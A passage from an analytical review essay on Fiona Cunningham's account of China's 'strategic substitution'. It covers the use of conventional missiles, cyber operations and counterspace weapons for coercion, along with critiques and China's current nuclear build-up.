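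At the end of 2015 China gathered its scattered cyber units into the Strategic Support Force. Cunningham says it is unclear how well this worked, and China dissolved the force in 2024, as she was finishing her manuscript. The PLA announced a separate force to run its information networks, and the cyber units moved to a Cyberspace Force, according to Kania. Cunningham found little evidence that China has any structure for coordinating its different means of deterrence, a point Kania also highlights. A president facing a cyberattack and a missile launch on the same day might read them as a single message, even though separate chains of command had planned them.

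### Counterspace weapons

China's search after the Belgrade bombing also led it to counterspace weapons, but there is less evidence about this decision than about the others. Cunningham infers from Jiang's speeches that he made the decision between late 2000 and late 2002. In 2002 he told an enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission that China would rely on multiple means of strategic deterrence, a phrase broad enough to cover all the substitutes.

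Cunningham concludes from her sources that the 1991 Gulf War taught the PLA that it needed its own satellites, to guide weapons and confirm that they had hit their targets. The PLA did not begin to contemplate attacks on other countries' satellites until the late 1990s, after the Taiwan Strait crisis, although many observers assume that China began planning to attack American satellites as soon as it saw their value in the Gulf War. China's satellite program is a better comparison than the bomber in one respect, because China wanted its own satellites for fighting and began pursuing them without any confrontation with the United States.

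Some of the technology for attacking satellites was ready before Jiang's decision. The Nautilus Institute's *Assessing China's ASAT Program* (ASAT means anti-satellite) cites a 1998 Pentagon report to Congress, which said China might already have lasers able to do damage under certain conditions. China was also studying ways to jam satellite signals. The Belgrade bombing therefore cannot have started the research. Cunningham has to show the narrower point that the crisis led China's leaders to turn research projects into weapons for coercion. Jiang's speeches support this only indirectly.

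Cunningham's evidence about purpose is stronger. The Chinese texts on space set out the logic of substituting other weapons for nuclear threats more plainly than any others she read. They describe space deterrence as much more credible than nuclear deterrence because it is more flexible, concentrates on military targets and does not directly kill anyone.

China dazzled an American reconnaissance satellite with a laser in about 2005. The book opens with a test on 11 January 2007. A medium-range missile launched from the Xichang space centre in Sichuan released an interceptor that hit a Chinese weather satellite 864 kilometres up, according to *Punching the U.S. Military's "Soft Ribs"* (2007). The collision threw out hundreds of fragments. Tellis (2007), in *China's Space Weapons*, describes this as Beijing's first successful anti-satellite test.

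Many analysts took the test as a warning to Washington or an attempt to force it into negotiations over space weapons. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis disagreed with both readings in a presentation summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007). They argued that these explanations relied on limited information and treated China as a single rational decision-maker, when it was a complicated bureaucracy with conflicting interests. Their argument applies more to the test than to Jiang's decision, which he had made at least four years earlier. Engineers and officials could have decided when and how to test a weapon that the leadership wanted for coercion. But if Kulacki and Lewis are right, the test is poor evidence of what the leadership wanted. Horowitz raised a similar doubt on ChinaTalk, saying that tests in space are so hard to hide that outsiders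 cannot easily tell whether China meant them to be seen.

The debris is also hard to reconcile with Chinese doctrine, which from the beginning sought to limit war in space. Cunningham attributes this aim to China's plans for its own satellites. The PLA intended to depend on space, so it had reason to fear retaliation there. It planned for calibrated escalation before it had the weapons or organisations to carry it out. Its doctrine often describes a series of steps, starting with revealing a capability or moving a satellite where the adversary will notice. China has since developed reversible means of attack, such as jamming and dazzling, as well as weapons that destroy their targets.

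China worried about retaliation in space while its own satellite fleet was still modest, and the PLA planned ahead for that vulnerability. With cyber operations, by contrast, China began to worry about retaliation against its networks only after it had come to depend on them.

### Other explanations

The available technology explains which substitutes China chose better than it explains when China chose them. China chose missiles over bombers partly because of the technology available, which also made cyberattacks possible for a poor military. But China studied computer viruses for eight years before it pursued them as weapons. Technology alone comes closest to explaining the missile case, because the missiles already existed and the intended buyers could not get them.

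Organisational interest is also strongest in the case of missiles. The Second Artillery asked for conventional missiles years before the crisis, to ensure its own survival. Cunningham accepts this and treats it as one of the accidents that determined which weapons China acquired. She argues, however, that a force can lobby for years without getting much, and that national leaders made missiles a priority only after the launches of 1995. With cyber operations, the leadership approved the idea first, and the various parts of the PLA then rushed to claim a share.

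Imitation of foreign militaries is another possible explanation for China's choice of weapons, but only a partial one. Zhao sees imitation as one of the forces behind China's nuclear programme, and Kania notes that PLA thinkers were absorbing the idea of a "revolution in military affairs", in which information would decide wars. The Gulf War inspired a new conventional strategy, under which the PLA was to prepare for "local wars under high-technology conditions". Zhang and Zhu, however, insisted that China must adapt foreign lessons to its own circumstances, which ruled out straightforward copying. The PLA still took its early ideas about cyberattack from American interest in computer viruses and from the Serbian militias. But it could not have borrowed its purpose for these weapons from the United States, because Washington used similar technology mainly to strengthen its conventional forces.

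The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that China was simply preparing to fight a conventional war. The Heritage Foundation's *The PLA's Interest in Space Dominance* explains Chinese interest in space this way, as part of a struggle to collect and use information while denying it to the enemy. Cunningham argues that coercion was the main purpose, not that it was the only one. The PLA's own writing about deterrence supports her on cyber and counterspace weapons.

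The argument is more doubtful for missiles. Cunningham's case that China first wanted them for leverage is more convincing than any claim that leverage is still their main purpose. She told ChinaTalk that as the missiles became more accurate, PLA texts dropped infrastructure and economic targets and concentrated on airfields, ships, radars and missile defences. Those are also the targets a commander would choose to win a battle, although she could fairly describe the change as calibration, since it avoids hitting civilians.

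Kania makes a different objection. She accepts that the crises mattered, but points out that each was also a display of American military power, so political and military motives are "closely entwined". The Gulf War offers a partial test, because it was the most impressive display and involved no confrontation with China. It led the PLA to modernise its conventional forces, but not to seek the substitutes. The missile decision also came before the carriers arrived. Kania's point is hardest to answer in the case of Belgrade. The bombing angered Jiang, but the officers who looked for a response studied the air war around it, and no document can show what they would have recommended if the embassy had never been hit.

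In Horowitz's view, some other event would have had the same effect. Cunningham's theory would still explain what followed if that event had been another confrontation with Washington. His view would undermine her theory only if China would have sought the same weapons for coercion without any confrontation, and China's long neglect of computer viruses suggests it would not have. The timing of the crisis may also have mattered. In 1999 China was too poor to buy everything, and Zhang could tell the PLA so. If the same shock had come fifteen years later, China's leaders would have had the money to consider the slower, conventional response.

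## Whether the approach works and whether China's nuclear build-up is replacing it

China has never tried strategic substitution in a serious crisis. Cunningham regards this as the approach's main limitation, since states have used nuclear threats and overwhelming conventional force before, though with mixed results. The evidence on whether the approach works is therefore indirect, such as US efforts to protect itself and the lessons PLA officers have drawn from other countries' wars.

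### American countermeasures

The United States has spread its forces in the Pacific across more locations, so that China gains less by hitting any one base. In 2019, partly because of China's growing missile force, it also left the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement with Moscow that barred both countries from having medium-range missiles on land. The United States has since placed Typhon missile launchers in the Philippines and helped allies acquire missiles that can strike back at China. At the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham said Chinese strategists had doubted that American allies would accept such weapons, and that the region's willingness seems to have surprised them.

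Dispersal offers only limited protection. China knows where Kadena Air Base in Japan is and could hit it even if American attacks on Chinese satellites left the PLA unsure which aircraft were there. Destroying China's missiles before launch would be the surest protection, but their launchers are mobile and hard to find.

The United States used to depend on a small number of large, expensive satellites. It now plans to add many smaller ones, as in the commercial Starlink network, so that losing a few would matter less. Horowitz pointed out on ChinaTalk in March 2025 that much of this had yet to happen. If it does, a Chinese attack on a satellite would have much less military effect, but it would still risk escalation, because it would break the unspoken limit on fighting in space and could raise fears about nuclear forces.

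In about 2017 and 2018, American cyber strategy shifted to an approach called "defend forward", in which American operators enter foreign networks and disrupt the systems that hackers use for attacks. US Cyber Command had concluded that cyber operations matter mainly because small peacetime intrusions add up, not because one attack can paralyse an enemy in a war. Cunningham says China has considered developing similar capabilities but has not given up on cyberattacks as a means of coercion.

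Cunningham thinks these countermeasures may matter less than they seem to, because even if the weapons lose their value after 20 or 30 years, they will have given China some leverage while its conventional forces were weak. She adds that the American reaction partly vindicates China's choice. The point about buying time is stronger. American spending on countermeasures shows that the Pentagon took the weapons seriously as a military problem, but not that they would have kept a president out of a war over Taiwan.

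### Cyber coercion after Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine let the PLA watch a major cyber power at war, and the results disappointed its analysts. On recent visits to China, Cunningham collected PLA publications in which analysts ask why Russian cyberattacks never had a decisive effect. They leave open whether the weapons or the Russians were at fault. The PLA could keep its plans if it blamed Russian incompetence, but would have to find leverage elsewhere if it blamed the weapons.

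Chinese civilian experts have moved towards the American view that cyber operations work through their cumulative effect, but the PLA has not. The best evidence is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers whose intrusions it reported in May 2023. The hackers had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, including American energy and water systems, often through routers and other common devices. Cunningham believes the intrusions match what PLA texts had long recommended: getting inside an adversary's infrastructure and letting the fear of disruption influence its behaviour. She also sees the alarm in Washington as a sign that this leverage works in peacetime.

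That reading is generous, because coercive leverage, as Cunningham defines it, has to affect an adversary's decisions, and the clearest effect so far has been on decisions about network security. Schneider observed that the more seriously China takes these operations, the more likely the owners of local water plants are to update their systems.

Kania thinks Volt Typhoon deserves much more attention than the book's mention "in passing". She is particularly interested in a secret meeting at which Chinese officials reportedly appeared to acknowledge the intrusions and linked them to American support for Taiwan. Public accounts do not make clear whether China meant to punish, coerce or deter. The American officials at the meeting were surprised, which suggests that they had not previously understood the intrusions as a message about Taiwan. That is a problem for any theory of calibrated signals.

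Kania worries more about how the same intrusions would look during a crisis. A hacker who enters a power company's network as a warning leaves much the same traces as one preparing to attack it, so American officials could easily mistake an intrusion meant to deter them for the start of a war.

China has also never shown that it could shut these systems down. Cunningham finds this puzzling, because states usually want to demonstrate a weapon they hope others will fear. Horowitz finds it less puzzling, because hackers have few ways into a well-defended network and may lose each one as soon as they use it. A convincing demonstration of a cyber weapon may therefore use it up, whereas a country can parade a missile and keep it.

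### Command and entanglement

Kania suggests that the Joint Operations Command Center, which answers to the Central Military Commission, could provide the coordination that China's cyber, missile and space forces seem to lack. China is also reportedly building a wartime command centre in Beijing that appears deep enough to survive a nuclear attack. The bunker would protect commanders, but it is not evidence that they have a procedure for using these forces together.

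Leaders can misread each other even when nobody has used a weapon. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, contacted his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning to attack. Chinese leaders had reportedly feared an attack.

Growing entanglement makes such mistakes more dangerous. At the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham said that entanglement makes escalation harder for China to control, whichever posture it adopts, and that space is the clearest case. China is building a satellite system to warn of nuclear attack, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pentagon estimate that it probably had five such satellites by early 2025. On land, the DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and crews can switch between them quickly. It appears to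 have taken over the regional nuclear role of the older DF-21. An American strike on DF-26 launchers that were firing at an airfield could therefore destroy part of China's nuclear force.

Strategic substitution is supposed to leave the United States with the choice of whether to use nuclear weapons first. Entanglement could put China in that position instead. If China disabled some American satellites and the United States attacked Chinese satellites in return, damaging China's early-warning system, Beijing would have to judge whether a nuclear strike was coming. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces.

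### Did Chinese leaders doubt nuclear threats?

The theory assumes that China's leaders thought nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham looks for this belief in several debates, the earliest of them at the end of the Cold War. The Harvard professor Alastair Iain Johnston had already documented a group in the PLA that wanted "limited nuclear deterrence". Under this policy, China would have acquired tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons to gain more options for escalating a conventional war.

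On ChinaTalk, Cunningham described newer sources showing that another group thought American and Soviet arms cuts might make nuclear weapons obsolete. Qian Xuesen, the father of China's missile programme, dismissed reports of a "post-nuclear era" as "deceiving people". By 1992 China's leaders had decided that they still needed nuclear weapons, but not many. The decision shows that they gave the weapons a modest role, but does not show what they thought of first-use threats.

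The debate resumed during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Cunningham says that China's leaders considered it unacceptable to threaten first use of nuclear weapons. They may have rejected the threat because it would not work, or because Mao and Deng Xiaoping had made the no-first-use policy orthodox. The reason matters today because a larger and more varied arsenal might remove doubts about credibility but would not by itself overturn an orthodoxy.

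The evidence is more direct after the Belgrade bombing in 1999, when Zhu Guangya voiced doubts about threats to use nuclear weapons first and PLA authors commonly judged nuclear weapons less credible than cyberattacks. The missile force's teaching materials from the early 2000s did not include a first-use campaign, which fits Cunningham's view that China was not preparing to carry out such threats. But the same materials covered nuclear signalling, which officers would hardly have taught if they had thought it useless, so some of them must have seen value in hinting at first use.

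Zhao adds that authoritative PLA documents include threatening nuclear use as an option for deterring major conventional strikes, and that senior Chinese diplomats are often unaware of these documents. Cunningham's premise is convincing for nuclear threats meant to win a war over Taiwan, but much less so for threats meant to protect missile bases.

### Was restraint a matter of money?

Zhao attributes China's small arsenal to scarcity and disputes the idea that Mao had a distinctive nuclear philosophy. Mao called nuclear weapons "paper tigers", but Stalin had also played down their importance, and in 1969 Mao led the drafting of a directive for the PLA to prepare for nuclear war. Zhao adds that the PLA has been receptive to Western nuclear ideas since the 1980s and, under Xi Jinping, faces few obstacles to acting on them.

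Scarcity doesn't easily explain some of the history in Zhao's own essay. In 1988, China developed a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon that kills mainly by radiation. Deng and other senior officials decided not to deploy it, and they also ended work on two types of tactical warhead. They thought weapons with such a low threshold for use conflicted with China's focus on deterrence. Deng wanted to save money, but China had already paid to develop the neutron bomb.

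Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, explains the build-up differently, arguing that China sizes its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. Their chief concern was that American missile defences and precision weapons could prevent China from retaliating.

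Cunningham's evidence poses a problem for this account. The PLA was already planning for American intervention in the mid-1990s, yet China kept its nuclear force small for roughly two more decades. That delay supports her claim that Chinese leaders were seeking non-nuclear leverage over Washington.

But Zhang's history also shows a weakness in strategic substitution, which depends on China's ability to retaliate. According to Zhang, China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. For much of the period Cunningham studies, China relied on American uncertainty about whether a few long-range missiles would survive. A build-up that makes retaliation more certain would therefore strengthen strategic substitution.

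### What the build-up looks like

Kristensen and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that China had about 620 nuclear warheads. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports the same figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report put the total in the "low 600s" through 2024 and noted slower production than in earlier years. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

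Estimates of the starting point differ more. Zhao uses the American government's figure of about 200 warheads in 2019, which would mean the arsenal has tripled, while Zhang's figure of 290 would mean it has slightly more than doubled. The current total is also uncertain, because Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos.

China has built 320 missile silos in three desert fields since 2020. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading, though they acknowledge that the satellites could have missed it.

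The composition of China's nuclear force is better evidence of its purpose than the total number of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has more than 400 warheads for intercontinental missiles and only about 100 for the regional missiles that would be most useful for limited first use around Taiwan, though the second figure is quite uncertain. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Xi has purged the Rocket Force's leaders for corruption, which makes him less likely to give the force warheads in peacetime. These arrangements suit a state that expects to retaliate, though China could move the warheads to the missiles during a crisis.

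The strongest evidence to the contrary is the Pentagon's assessment that China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. A president might more readily believe a threat to use one. But the Pentagon says the PLA wants them for "limited nuclear counterstrikes against military targets" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), which would still be retaliation.

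### Launch on warning

China also seems to be preparing to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's warheads land. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's findings, describes a system that detects an intercontinental missile in 90 seconds and raises an alert in three to four minutes. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. It is unclear from reports of the exercise whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional.

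Horowitz asked on ChinaTalk why a country with more warheads would need to launch them faster. Cunningham answered that it depends on where the missiles are. An enemy can see a silo, so the missile inside may survive only if China launches it before an attack hits the silo. China previously relied on hiding truck-mounted missiles, but Chinese experts now acknowledge that American sensors are getting better at finding them.

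Launch on warning is compatible with no first use as long as the warning is correct. If the warning is false, China would start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, told an international conference that launch on warning would be incompatible with China's pledge. Zhao concludes that Fu did not know the PLA was pursuing that posture.

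### Who shapes nuclear strategy

Cunningham (2023) wrote in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* that outsiders did not know why China was modernising its arsenal so quickly. She has since been more definite, saying on ChinaTalk that the main purpose was a more reliable ability to retaliate against the United States. Her recent interviews in China also pointed to a looser political motive, a belief that a larger arsenal would make Washington more prudent. She has found little evidence that China is embracing first use or has changed its mind about the credibility of nuclear threats.

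In her CLM interview, Cunningham said the key factor behind the faster build-up was changes in who influences nuclear strategy. Domestic politics is also a main theme of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, which Sukin and Mukherjee introduced in September 2025 in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*. Cunningham did not contribute to the roundtable, but its essay on China, *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* (Leveringhaus, 2025), supports her. It describes how Xi has centralised decisions while the community of engineers, physicists and academics who once debated nuclear policy has shrunk. Several Chinese experts did not foresee the silo fields.

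Domestic change helps explain the timing of the build-up. Chinese officials were already complaining about American missile defences in the late 1990s, so that worry alone cannot explain why the build-up accelerated 20 years later. Zhao also emphasises Xi, who he thinks holds a largely unexamined belief that a stronger arsenal will stabilise relations with the United States. Although their conclusions differ, Zhao and Cunningham both see a political motive that does not depend on detailed plans for nuclear war. Cunningham is reassured by the absence of a first-use plan, while Zhao worries that few people around Xi can question him.

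### Three possible futures

Cunningham sees three ways forward for China. The first is to continue with strategic substitution, if it remains confident in its information-age weapons. China is still investing in them. Kristensen and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth in Chinese missile brigades to conventional missiles, and Erickson reports that China has fielded a conventional version of the DF-27 with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. Such missiles would extend the threat well beyond American bases near Taiwan.

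China could instead turn to nuclear first use. Cunningham thinks this might happen if its leaders lost confidence in the substitutes or if Xi came to believe that nuclear threats would work against the United States. Cyberattacks and strikes on satellites would then become steps towards a Chinese nuclear threat, much as they are for Russia. This possibility worries her most, because China's new forces would let it switch much faster than before. Training for a first-use campaign, or warheads kept ready beside regional missiles, would be better evidence of this shift than more silos.

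The remaining possibility is a decisive conventional victory, which Cunningham does not think China can yet achieve over Taiwan. But China's conventional forces have improved enough that it might now use the substitutes to break a stalemate, rather than to avert defeat as it wanted in the 1990s.

Kania thinks China is pursuing all three at once and sees no clear change in its position on first use. In her view, the nuclear build-up follows a logic similar to strategic substitution, because more varied nuclear weapons also give leaders more options for escalation. Cunningham's account begins when the PLA was too poor to buy everything, but for the past decade China has not had to choose so carefully. Kania suggests watching which forces get the money if a weaker economy makes China choose again.
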